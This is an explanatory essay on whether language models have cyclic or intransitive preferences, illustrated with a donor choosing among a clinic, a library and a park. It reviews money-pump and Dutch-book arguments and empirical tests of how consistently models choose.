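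That result applies to mixtures of Bradley–Terry models because they are random utility models. If you add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's score and rank the options by their totals, the probability that A ranks above B is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. A coin flip gives the same probabilities as drawing a ranking completely at random, which puts A above B half the time. Choosing at random among any number of sets of scores still gives one fixed probability distribution over rankings, which is all that a random utility model requires. (Chawla and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for one set of scores with independent noise.) So if a model's choice probabilities fit no mixture of rankings, adding more Bradley–Terry components won't make the mixture fit them.

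In the earlier example, the model makes each choice in the cycle 90% of the time, but a single Bradley–Terry ranking predicts 50%. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices, so the probabilities that a mixture of rankings gives the three choices add up to at most 2. The mixture's best fit is therefore two-thirds for each choice. This reduces the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.05, but the mixture still predicts 67% where the true figure is 90%.

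The two studies conflict less than this suggests. They tested different models, and a very small irregularity is enough to fail the strict test. Chawla and colleagues also seem to have pooled wordings and orders before fitting their mixtures, and such pooling made four of the five models in the other study consistent with some mixture. This makes the results compatible, but it weakens the case for a parliament. If a model has one ranking when prompted to play a professional comedian and another when it isn't, its preference depends on context, and a donor who keeps the wording fixed would see only one of the rankings.

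### Comparing one attribute at a time

A chooser with a single fixed rule can also go round in a cycle. Suppose the model has these estimates for the three grants:

| Grant | People who would use it | Benefit to each user, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 400 | 9 |
| Library | 450 | 6 |
| Park | 500 | 3 |

Suppose a language model compares a clinic, a library and a park in pairs, giving most weight to the number of users. Because the estimates are rough, it ignores differences of 60 users or fewer and decides by the benefit to each user instead. The clinic and the library differ by 50 users, so the model picks the clinic, which benefits each user more. The library and the park also differ by 50, so it picks the library for the same reason. But the park has 100 more users than the clinic, so the model picks the park over the clinic, which completes a cycle.

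Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, illustrated this rule with an employer who wants the brightest applicant but distrusts small gaps in IQ scores. The employer treats applicants within three points of each other as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. Decision theorists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It involves no randomness or conflict between values, and each step is easy to defend. It can produce the cycle every time, which no mixture of rankings can.

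The rule doesn't have to ignore small differences completely. In Tversky's more general model, the chooser takes the difference between two options on each attribute, applies a function φ to it, and adds up the results. A is better than B if

Σ φ_i(u_i(A) − u_i(B)) > 0

where u_i is an option's value on attribute i. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is always transitive only if every φ is a straight line. If a gap of 100 users counts for even slightly more than twice a gap of 50, some possible set of options will form a cycle.

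Tversky then designed gambles to produce such cycles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards gave the prizes in figures but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring chances looked almost alike. Between neighbouring gambles, one volunteer chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time. Between the two extremes, the same volunteer chose the better chance 85% of the time. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. Among 15 students selected because they seemed to follow the rule, 31% of triples formed cycles. Tversky's model predicted 30%, and the best-fitting transitive probabilities predicted 20%.

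The evidence that people generally choose this way is poor. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow for participants having different true rankings. As the previous section described, Regenwetter and colleagues found only one clear violation among Tversky's eight selected volunteers. Birnbaum (2010) tested other implications of lexicographic semiorders and found that few people's choices fitted any version of them.

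There is hardly any evidence either way for language models. Song and colleagues found few violations with Tversky's gambles, but their prompts stated the chances as fractions or percentages, which removed the feature of Tversky's cards that encouraged people to overlook small differences. The models also had to answer with one token, so they could not write out a comparison of the attributes. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 shared a cycle that appeared in both presentation orders. This cycle is a better candidate because a fixed rule would produce the same cycle in either order, but that study did not try to identify the rule behind it.

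### Predicting a choice instead of making one

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models will have cyclic preferences however large they grow, because they are next-word predictors. He makes three assumptions:

- The model assigns probabilities to the possible answers. It then outputs either the most probable one, known as greedy selection, or one drawn at random.
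- The probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that they depend on what the questions mean. For choices, this implies that one distribution over rankings determines the answers to all three pairs.
- The model spreads its probability over enough different rankings.

In his example, applied to the grants, the model assigns probability 0.4 to the ranking clinic, library, park. It assigns 0.2 each to library, park, clinic; park, clinic, library; and park, library, clinic. The answers "clinic" over "library", "library" over "park" and "park" over "clinic" then each have probability 0.6. A model that always outputs the most probable answer will give all three, so its preferences will form a cycle every time.

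The arithmetic is Condorcet's, but Goldstein adds a reason to think that prediction leads to a cycle when valuing would not. A chooser who was unsure how to rank the grants could give each one 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, and average the points using the same probabilities. All three grants would score 1, so the chooser would be indifferent between them. With other points one grant might come out ahead, but each grant would still have a single score, so no cycle could arise. A predictor picks the most likely answer to each question separately, without forming these averages.

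The conclusion is too strong, because uncertainty about rankings doesn't guarantee a cycle. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for clinic, library, park; 0.3 for clinic, park, library; and 0.3 for library, clinic, park. No ranking has a probability above 0.5, but the most probable answer for every pair agrees with the first ranking, so there is no cycle. Goldstein also claims that a model that draws its answers at random can cycle as soon as it has two rankings. This is false if the two rankings differ only in the order of neighbouring options. Where it is true, the cycle may only be due to chance, which can also produce cycles in a model with a stable preference for each pair.

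The study of moral principles measured the probabilities that Goldstein's argument is about. Greedy selection would have led to a cycle in 24 of the 60 sets, so cycles were common but not inevitable. His assumption of semantic coherence also usually failed, since few sets fitted any distribution over rankings. Goldstein could reply that he is describing an ideally rational model, and that a model with incoherent probabilities is already not ideally rational. That reply defends the claim in his title, but it gives the donor no reason to expect a cycle.

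His argument is weakest for models trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce answers that earn a higher reward. Goldstein mentions this kind of training in a footnote and sets it aside as irrelevant. Yet his reason for expecting the probabilities to stay spread out is that the model has to match varied human text, and that training penalises extreme predictions. A model that earns more for answering "clinic" than "library" does best by answering "clinic" every time. GPT-5.2 followed one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in half of its sets, even without reasoning first. And in the tests on gambles, the Llama versions trained only to predict text, which should be the worst affected on Goldstein's account, showed no violations. (This is weak evidence, because a model that mostly answers by position would also have passed.)

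Reinforcement learning doesn't rule out cycles, though, and could even strengthen them. Suppose three raters have Condorcet's rankings and each rewards the answers they agree with. Two of them reward "clinic" when the alternative is the library, two reward "library" when the alternative is the park, and two reward "park" when the alternative is the clinic. A model that learned to maximise this reward would give these cyclic answers every time.

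The contrast between predicting and valuing is weaker when a model reasons before answering. The model can write down a score for each grant and then name the one with the higher score. It still predicts every word, but together the words compare values. Its choices will be transitive if it gives each grant the same score whichever pair the donor names. Reversals and cycles can still occur if its reasoning varies from one occasion to the next, because the uncertainty is then in the reasoning instead of the final answer.

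### What each explanation predicts for a conversation

These explanations mostly concern questions asked separately. Their implications for a conversation are predictions, which depend on how the model uses its earlier answers.

Suppose the model is equally likely to answer from each of Condorcet's three rankings. If the donor asks about each of the three pairs in a fresh conversation, the answers will form a cycle a third of the time, because (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. If the model draws a new ranking for every question, cycles will be just as common within one conversation. But earlier answers in the transcript might narrow down which ranking the model uses. After the model picks the clinic over the library, only the rankings of voters 1 and 3 fit its answer. If it then picks the library over the park, only voter 1's ranking is left, and it will pick the clinic over the park. Its choices would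 then conflict only between conversations. Two donors who each asked about the clinic and the library would get different answers 44% of the time, with no inconsistency visible in either conversation.

Goldstein similarly allows that a capable model that can see its earlier answers could keep its later answers consistent with them. Each conversation would then have its own coherent agent, even if the underlying model has none.

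Attribute comparison, by contrast, should produce the same cycle throughout a conversation and in every new one, as long as the model keeps to its rule, and the answer about any one pair should rarely change. If the donor compares two grants and then the winner with the third, whichever grant enters last will win. A conversation could also move in small steps to an option the model would reject if it compared that option directly with the first. Tversky describes a car buyer who accepts one cheap accessory after another, then realises he would rather have the basic $2,089 car than pay $504 for all of them.

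Tversky also thought that people who see one complete option at a time are more likely to give each an overall value, while people who consider the options one attribute at a time are more likely to compare them on each attribute. If models are similar, a donor who asks a model to assess each grant separately should see fewer cycles than one who asks it to compare the grants criterion by criterion.

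| Explanation | Three pairs in one conversation | Three pairs in fresh conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Several rankings, and the transcript selects one | No cycle, but the ranking varies between conversations | Frequent reversals and some cycles |
| Several rankings, with a new draw for each question | Cycles as often as in fresh conversations | Frequent reversals and some cycles |
| Attribute comparison | The same cycle each time | The same cycle each time |
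| Next-word prediction | No cycle, if the model is capable enough to use its earlier answers | A cycle each time under greedy selection, if the probabilities have Goldstein's pattern |

For models that answer without reasoning, lowering the temperature is another way to test whether cycles come from noise. If a model has one ranking and some noise, its cycles should disappear as the temperature falls to zero. If it instead gives each of the three answers in a cycle a probability of two-thirds at a temperature of 1, the share of answer triples that form a cycle rises from 33% at that temperature to 52% at 0.5 and 100% at zero.

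The predictions about conversation appear to be untested. The mixture model draws a new ranking for every comparison, and its data came from separate prompts, so it cannot show whether a ranking persists. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives some support for the idea that a transcript can settle a choice. In a game with a secret choice, the model had made no particular choice until one appeared in its context. Once its own choice was in the context, its later preference matched that choice in about 99% of continuations. This shows that a model can keep to one choice, but not that it carries a ranking over to other pairs.

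Armstrong's experiment comes closer because the planted "Yes" or "No" answered a different question from the one that followed. Within each model, most of the first answer's influence passed through a single direction in the model's internal activity, which was the same for every topic. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect. If the transcript led the model to adopt a ranking of particular options, the influence would probably depend more on the topic. A shared direction looks more like a general tendency to follow or depart from an earlier "Yes", which could complete a cycle among the grants as easily as prevent one.

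## The money-pump argument against cyclic preferences

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that a trader could repeatedly charge someone who has them for trades that lead back to where they started. A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than an outcome it could have had.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, gave the first example, which they credited to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate one to the assistant one, because each time the extra prestige is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The head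 of department lets him move from the lowest post to the middle one for $25, and then to the highest for another $25. The head then offers him the post he started with, for a further fee.

### The standard pump

Suppose the donor now prefers the clinic to the library, the library to the park, and the park to the clinic. The donor has pledged a grant to the clinic and has $100 to spare. A broker offers to move the pledge to another project for $10 each time.

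| Offer | Why the donor accepts | Pledge afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Clinic | $100 |
| Swap the clinic for the park | Prefers the park to the clinic | Park | $90 |
| Swap the park for the library | Prefers the library to the park | Library | $80 |
| Swap the library for the clinic | Prefers the clinic to the library | Clinic | $70 |

The donor values each swap at more than $10, yet after three swaps has the original pledge and $30 less, and the broker can start again. A single fee would be enough for the argument. If only the last swap cost $10, the donor would end up with the clinic and $90, but could have kept the clinic and $100 by refusing every offer.

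The argument has five steps:

1. The donor has the three preferences, and they stay the same throughout the trades.
2. For each swap, there is some small fee that the donor would pay to get the preferred grant.
3. The donor follows these preferences at each offer.
4. The donor therefore pays for the clinic, which they could have kept for nothing.
5. Being open to a loss of this kind shows that the preferences are irrational.

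Davidson and his co-authors put more weight on a simpler argument, which needs no trader or fees. They thought a rational choice is one where the chooser prefers no other available option. Mr. S. can't make such a choice, because for each of the three jobs there is another he prefers. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks a person with cyclic preferences may reasonably take one of the options anyway, which is why later philosophers have concentrated on the payments. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) is the fullest defence of the money-pump argument.

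### Foresight and the upfront pump

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees the whole series coming can stop it. The donor can reason backward from the last offer, a method called backward induction. At that offer, the donor would hold the library and pay to get the clinic. Accepting the second offer would lead to the clinic, so the donor would decline it and keep the park, which they prefer. The donor therefore accepts only the first offer, paying $10 once to move from the clinic to the park.

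Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump. He also thinks the argument would be weak if it relied on surprise, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. The broker needs a scheme that works on a donor who knows every offer in advance.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a money pump that relies on the broker repeating any offer the donor refuses. The broker makes three offers in all. A donor who reasons backwards from the last offer sees that refusing the first leads to the library, while accepting it leads to accepting the other two and ending up with the clinic, minus the fees. If the fees are small, the donor prefers the second outcome, and so pays them despite looking ahead.

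This scheme requires the donor to predict what would happen after a refusal that the calculation treats as irrational. It therefore assumes that donors who had just chosen irrationally would choose rationally from then on and would trust themselves to do so. They might not, and the reasoning can fail if the donor expects mistakes after one of the moves.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by asking for the money first. In their upfront pump the donor again starts with the clinic, and accepting any offer ends the series:

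```
Offer 1: pay $10 to keep the clinic?
 ├─ Accept: clinic, $10 poorer
 └─ Refuse
     Offer 2: swap the clinic for the library, free?
      ├─ Accept: library
      └─ Refuse
          Offer 3: swap the clinic for the park, free?
           ├─ Accept: park
           └─ Refuse: clinic
```

At offer 3 the donor would take the park, since they prefer it to the clinic. At offer 2 the choice is therefore between the library now and the park later, and the donor would take the library. At offer 1 the choice is between the clinic for $10 and the library. The donor prefers the clinic even at that price, so they pay. They could have kept the clinic for nothing by refusing all three offers.

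The donor no longer needs to trust their own rationality after making an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing offer 1 is rational. The donor then reaches offer 2 still trusting themselves to choose rationally. If refusing offer 2 were rational too, they would expect to take the park at offer 3. But they prefer the library to the park, so refusing offer 2 can't be rational, and they would accept the library. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads to the library, which the donor likes less than the clinic for $10. So refusing offer 1 isn't rational, which contradicts the supposition.

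The loss can be large. Suppose the donor would always pay one cent more for the preferred grant in each pair, however much both cost. The broker can then plan about 100 million offers that run through the cycle repeatedly, with the price falling by a cent each time. The same reasoning leads the donor to accept the first offer, which is to keep the clinic for $1,000,000.02. Few people would keep the same preferences between grants at that expense, but the $10 version is enough for the argument.

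Arif Ahmed suggests a way out that he calls self-regulation. The donor avoids, where possible, any option that could lead to an outcome they would never pick if all the outcomes were available at once. Nobody would pick the clinic for $10 when they could have it for free, so the donor refuses offer 1. They then take the library at offer 2 and have lost no money. Gustafsson replies that the proof above still applies, because the donor knows that refusing leads to the library and prefers the clinic for $10 to the library.

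He also describes a pump that self-regulation doesn't block. Suppose a lottery will decide which of the three grants receives the donor's pledge, with equal chances for each. The broker asks for $10 to leave the arrangement alone. If the donor refuses, the broker will wait for the draw and then offer, for $20, to swap the winner for the grant the donor prefers to it. Whichever grant wins, the donor would accept the swap. Each grant therefore has the same chance whether the donor pays $10 now or refuses and pays $20 later. Both courses the donor can expect to follow end in a payment, so self-regulation rules out neither, and the donor pays the $10. But the donor could have kept the lottery for free by refusing both offers.

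### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen and others have defended resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan even when one would have chosen differently without it. A resolute donor decides at the start to refuse all three offers in the upfront pump. When the broker offers the park at offer 3, the donor keeps the clinic and all their money.

But the donor is supposed to prefer the park to the clinic, so the refusal needs an explanation. Gustafsson considers the possible explanations and rejects them all.

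The donor may act against the preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a preference is meant to take account of everything the donor cares about at that moment. A defender can answer that the plan saves the donor $10, since the donor ends up with the clinic either way. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan at offer 1 but is no reason to keep to it at offer 3, when the broker is no longer asking for money and the donor is only choosing between the park and the clinic.

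If adopting the plan has made the donor prefer the clinic to the park, the donor is safe because they have given up one of the preferences in the cycle, which is the change that the money-pump argument supports.

Third, the donor may have made it impossible to switch, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson objects that the original series of offers doesn't include this option. Even if the donor did have it, it could have a drawback large enough to make it unattractive, which would leave the donor with the original offers.

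Finally, the donor may care about keeping to the plan, or about not being exploited. "The park, after breaking my plan" would then be a different option from "the park". Redescribing options in this way can make any set of choices consistent, so Gustafsson limits it. He treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. In his view, rationality requires indifference here, because having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it are gone. He applies similar reasoning to a donor who refuses offer 1 because they dislike being exploited. That donor can already predict that they won't end up with the clinic for free, so they should treat that outcome as lost.

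The replies about changed preferences and tied hands are convincing, but the other two are less so. Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which defenders of resolute choice deny. His limit on redescription depends, as he acknowledges, on a view about what is worth caring about, and many people care about keeping their resolutions.

Even if resolute choice is rational, it protects the donor only by stopping them from acting on the whole cycle. If a preference is a disposition to choose, a donor who reliably keeps the clinic at offer 3 doesn't prefer the park in that situation, whatever they would choose if the broker offered only that swap. Gustafsson instead defines a preference as a disposition to rank options mentally when comparing them, and on his definition the donor still has the cycle. On either definition, the donor's responses to the broker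 would look like those of someone who ranks the clinic first.

### Fees that are too large and traders who never come

The broker needs a fee small enough that the donor will pay it. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, so they should be willing to give up some money, or something else they care about, to get it. If even one cent is too much, the broker can offer a lottery in which the donor has a small chance of paying it.

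*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short online post, objects that the chances can't shrink forever either. A lottery needs a physical process that produces the right probability, and no process can produce one as low as, say, one divided by Graham's number, which is too large to write out in digits. An agent's preferences could therefore be too weak for it to pay any fee that anyone could actually charge. The author concedes that "probably nothing" follows from this. Such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among the three options, except that it would go round the cycle for free as often as anyone asked. The objection therefore rescues only cyclic preferences on which the agent would stake nothing, which doesn't help Mr. S., who cares about differences of $500.

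A more practical worry is that the broker may never turn up. Most people who give to charity will never meet a trader who knows their preferences and can rearrange their grants, and whether anyone could exploit a real language model this way is an empirical question. Gustafsson replies that if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never being tested. He isn't predicting losses, so he isn't troubled by evidence that real people don't let traders pump them indefinitely. If they escape by revising their preferences, they have given up the preferences he considers irrational.

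This reply makes the argument harder to refute but less important in practice. A donor who will choose one grant, once, can't conclude that a cycle will cost them anything. The principle also has to be about irrational action rather than loss. If a rich eccentric fined everyone with transitive preferences, nobody would infer that those preferences are irrational. In the upfront pump, nobody imposes the loss on the donor, who knowingly pays for something they could have had for nothing.

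### Being exploitable and being irrational

It is still hard to say where the donor goes wrong. Paying $10 at offer 1 is sensible because the donor would otherwise finish with the library, and the choices they would make at offers 2 and 3 are sensible too. Rabinowicz, who devised the persistent pump, questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

Brian Hedden compares such a person with the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Yet neither has irrational preferences. Perhaps the donor at offer 1 and the donor at offer 3 are like two players who can't rely on each other.

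Gustafsson answers that the dilemma arises only because the two players want different things. The donor has the same preferences at every offer and knows everything that has happened, so they ought to be able to cooperate with themselves. The cycle in their preferences prevents this, so he blames the preferences and not any of the choices. This is a good answer to the comparison, because someone with a fixed ranking would not undermine their own earlier or later choices in this way.

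Another objection is that money-pump arguments would make everyone's preferences count as irrational, even ordinary ones. Suppose a donor gets an endless series of offers, each of which adds a dollar to what the donor already has, but anyone who accepts all of them must give everything back and pay a fee. A donor with an ordinary liking for money seems bound to accept each offer, and so to lose. Gustafsson points out that it can't be rational to accept them all, because if it were, the donor would foresee the loss at the first offer and refuse.

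Gustafsson tentatively suggests that the donor should instead walk away at the start. But wherever the donor stops, they also give up a dollar they could certainly have had. Ordinary preferences can therefore make missing out on a sure gain unavoidable, so Gustafsson can't treat it as proof of irrationality. His argument works only if paying for what one already has is worse in some way.

### The case for cyclic preferences

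Some philosophers think that a person can have good reasons for each preference in a cycle. Stuart Rachels developed an influential example in the 1990s. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a version that begins with one year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly less intense pain, then 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense again, and so on. The last of the 26 possibilities is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each possibility seems better than the next, because a slight relief doesn't make up for pain that lasts a hundred times as long. Yet the year of agony seems worse than mild pain of any duration.

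In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) asks a similar pair of questions about a very long life. Would it be better to suffer a pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long? And would it be better to have fifteen mosquito bites a month plus two years of torture, or sixteen mosquito bites a month and no torture? Temkin has put these questions to thousands of people and estimates that over 95% choose the shorter pain in the first case and over 95% choose the extra mosquito bite in the second. A series of small steps like those in the first question leads from the torture to the extra monthly bite, so the two answers conflict if "better than" is transitive.

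Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, it makes sense to multiply intensity by duration. When one is torture and the other is an itch, most people refuse to add up the itching. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome could then have a score, and transitivity would follow. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter, and how much they matter, can change with the alternative, so there is no reason to expect the comparisons to be transitive.

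He admits that much depends on this. A buyer can find the best of seven cars in six comparisons by comparing two, dropping the worse one and bringing in the next. But if "better than" isn't transitive, a car dropped early might be better than the winner. The donor who compares grants two at a time also assumes transitivity.

Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive, but he now thinks that claim was too strong. Instead, he holds that three attractive principles can't all be true: transitivity, the principle that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts much longer, and the principle that trivial pain is never as bad as torture, however long it lasts. He thinks he must give up one of them but can't bring himself to reject any.

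*Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity of "better than"*, a reply by Voorhoeve, attributes the conflict to a mental shortcut much like Tversky's rule of ignoring small differences. Neighbouring pains in the series are similar in intensity, so people may compare them by duration and neglect small reductions in intensity that add up over many steps. This is a reason to distrust the judgments about neighbouring pains, though a shortcut can still lead to a correct answer.

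The money-pump argument doesn't show which of Temkin's principles is false. It concerns the preferences a person can rationally have, while his puzzle concerns which outcomes are better. If outcomes can form a cycle, each better than the next, someone who always prefers the better of two will be open to exploitation because their judgments are correct. A defender of cycles might accept this consequence or deny that such a person has to act on every preference.

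Chrisoula Andreou takes the second course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the example behind this, Warren Quinn's self-torturer. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go one higher. He also prefers 0 to 1,000, because 1,000 is agony. If he follows his preference every week, he will end up with $10 million and a life he finds unbearable, even though nobody has taken any money from him.

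Andreou argues that a person can judge some outcomes in a loop acceptable and others unacceptable, independently of how they compare in pairs. The man can then sensibly stop at a setting he finds acceptable, even though he would prefer the next one. This view allows his preferences to remain cyclic but drops the assumption that a rational person follows their preferences at every step. It faces the same difficulty as resolute choice, because each week he can still gain $10,000 by moving up one setting, without feeling any difference.

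### What follows if the premises hold

If all the premises are true, nobody can rationally prefer the clinic to the library, the library to the park and the park to the clinic at the same time. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the upfront pump to cycles of any length by adding one offer for each additional option. The argument doesn't show which preference to give up, so the donor can't use it to decide which grant to fund.

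The upfront pump also doesn't cover every failure of transitivity. Someone might prefer the clinic to the library and the library to the park, but have no view about how the clinic compares with the park. Their preferences contain no cycle, so the pump would not work on them. Gustafsson offers separate pumps for incomplete preferences and for other violations of transitivity, but these need further assumptions.

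The argument applies only to preferences that a person holds together and keeps throughout the trades, so it is not an objection to changing one's mind. Davidson and his co-authors treated Mr. S.'s choices as evidence of lasting dispositions, and they would have reconsidered their verdict if they had learned that he changed his mind about two of the jobs partway through. Suppose the donor pays $10 to move the pledge from the clinic to the library when the clinic's nurse resigns, and another $10 to move it back when a replacement arrives. The donor ends up with the original pledge and $20 less, just like someone caught in a money pump. But the donor may have had a coherent ranking of the grants at every point, and paid to move the pledge only because the clinic's staffing changed.

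## Tests of risk, added options and guaranteed losses

A model whose preferences never form a cycle can still choose inconsistently. It might prefer the clinic to the library, then reverse that choice when both projects depend on the same planning permission, or when the donor adds a third proposal that is worse than either. It might also give the donor probabilities that cannot all be right. Researchers have tested models for each of these failures, mostly with questions about money.

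### Choices between lotteries

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen, Llama and Olmo models against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Two of these, independence and continuity, concern lotteries. Suppose a model prefers the clinic to the library. The donor then says that either project has a 67% chance of getting planning permission, and that the money will go to the park if the council refuses. Independence requires the model to keep preferring the clinic, because the park is equally likely to get the money either way.

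The researchers' continuity test offered a choice between a certain $20 and a lottery that paid $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the lottery once and never switched back. In an independence test, the model chose between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The transitivity tests included moral choices, such as telling a lie that saves someone's life, telling the truth and letting the person die, or staying silent and letting the person die. For completeness, the researchers asked each question in both orders and counted any change of answer as a failure. Position bias therefore lowers the completeness score, even for a model that has a full ranking.

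Violations were widespread among models that answered immediately and less common among models that reasoned first. Similarly, when models chose between a sure sum and a gamble without reasoning, many gambled about equally often whatever the gamble was worth. With reasoning, they switched sharply to the gamble once its expected value exceeded the sure sum.

Some of this improvement may come from better arithmetic. The continuity and independence prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so every question had a right answer that the model could calculate. A donor who asks about a clinic and a library gives the model no such goal. Reasoning also doesn't always determine the model's choice. In one transcript, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30, reasoned that it had no preferences and should answer "Indifferent", and then picked the $30.

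Compliance with the four conditions fell modestly when Tak and colleagues steered models towards an emotion. In one moral question, the model could either save one person for certain or take a gamble with a 25% chance of saving five people and a 75% chance of saving three. The gamble always saves more people. Qwen3-4B chose it when steered towards anger, but chose to save one person when told to act afraid. This is a single answer from a small model playing a role, but it shows that an emotional instruction can lead a model to choose an option that clearly saves fewer lives.

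### Adding an option that nobody should pick

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests twelve models on investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and a standard deviation as a measure of risk. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, the researchers checked whether it also preferred A to C. Eleven models did so in 95.7% to 100% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%. Cycles were therefore rare compared with the 50% expected if a model chose at random on the last pair. Two alternative wordings of the prompt lowered some models' scores to about 89%.

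The researchers then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. A condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that this leave the odds between the original two unchanged. The study scores each case with

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model picks the clinic over the library 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. The donor adds a second library plan that costs more and holds fewer books, and the model now picks the clinic and the original library 45% of the time each. The odds have fallen to 1 to 1, a threefold change, so I = 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the odds did not change.

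No model scored 1. The last column of the table gives the change in odds that would produce each average score if every case were alike.

| Model | Transitivity | Added-option score | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3 times |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3 times |
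| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15 times |

A model can pass the transitivity test and fail the added-option test because transitivity depends only on which of two options the model is more likely to pick, while the added-option score also depends on how much more likely it is. If Gemma 4 picks one portfolio over another 99% of the time and adding a third option cuts those odds fifteenfold, it still prefers the first portfolio to the second 87% of the time. If it starts at 75%, the same change lowers the figure to about 17%, which reverses its preference. The transitivity test would miss even this reversal, since it never shows the model three options at once.

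Adding a plainly inferior portfolio gives a model no information about the two already on offer, unlike the frog's legs on the restaurant menu. Having several rankings wouldn't justify a change of choice either, because if the new portfolio comes last in every ranking, adding it never changes which option comes first.

The researchers suspect position bias and report that models that treated two identical portfolios differently also tended to fail the added-option test. That link looks weak, since the correlation between the two scores across the twelve models is only about 0.24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did fairly well on the added-option test despite an extreme bias between identical portfolios.

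Position bias mattered when the choice was close. The researchers swapped the order of each pair and counted how often seven open-weight models picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of cases when the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standards. When the researchers asked for an explanation first, the estimated position bias became larger in all four models tested, and in one it also changed direction.

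### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, although each one looks fair to the person accepting it. Suppose a model tells the donor that the council has a 70% chance of approving the clinic and a 40% chance of not approving it. Those figures make 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the council approves, and 40 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Anyone who buys both pays $1.10 and gets back $1.

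A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities, whereas a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. A model could rank every grant transitively and still give the council those two probabilities, or it could have consistent probabilities and cyclic preferences. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of stated probabilities is safe from Dutch books if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them.

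*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes searches for three kinds of mistake that allow a Dutch book. A model may give two descriptions of the same event different probabilities, rate an event as less likely than a special case of it, or give probabilities that add up to the wrong total. A Dutch book doesn't show how serious the mistake is, because a bettor can increase any guaranteed loss by raising the stakes.

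Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, solve this problem by limiting the total stake to 1 and finding the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

Here p_i is the model's probability for event i, and M_ij is 1 if that event happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The stake b_i is positive for a bet on the event and negative for a bet against it. The inner part of the formula finds the bettor's worst outcome for each set of bets, and the outer part picks the bets that make this worst outcome as good as possible. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, can solve this exactly.

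In the council example, the bettor sells the model half of each ticket, takes in 55 cents and pays out 50, for a guaranteed profit of $0.05. The profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. Lowering both by 0.05, to 65% and 35%, makes them add up to 100%.

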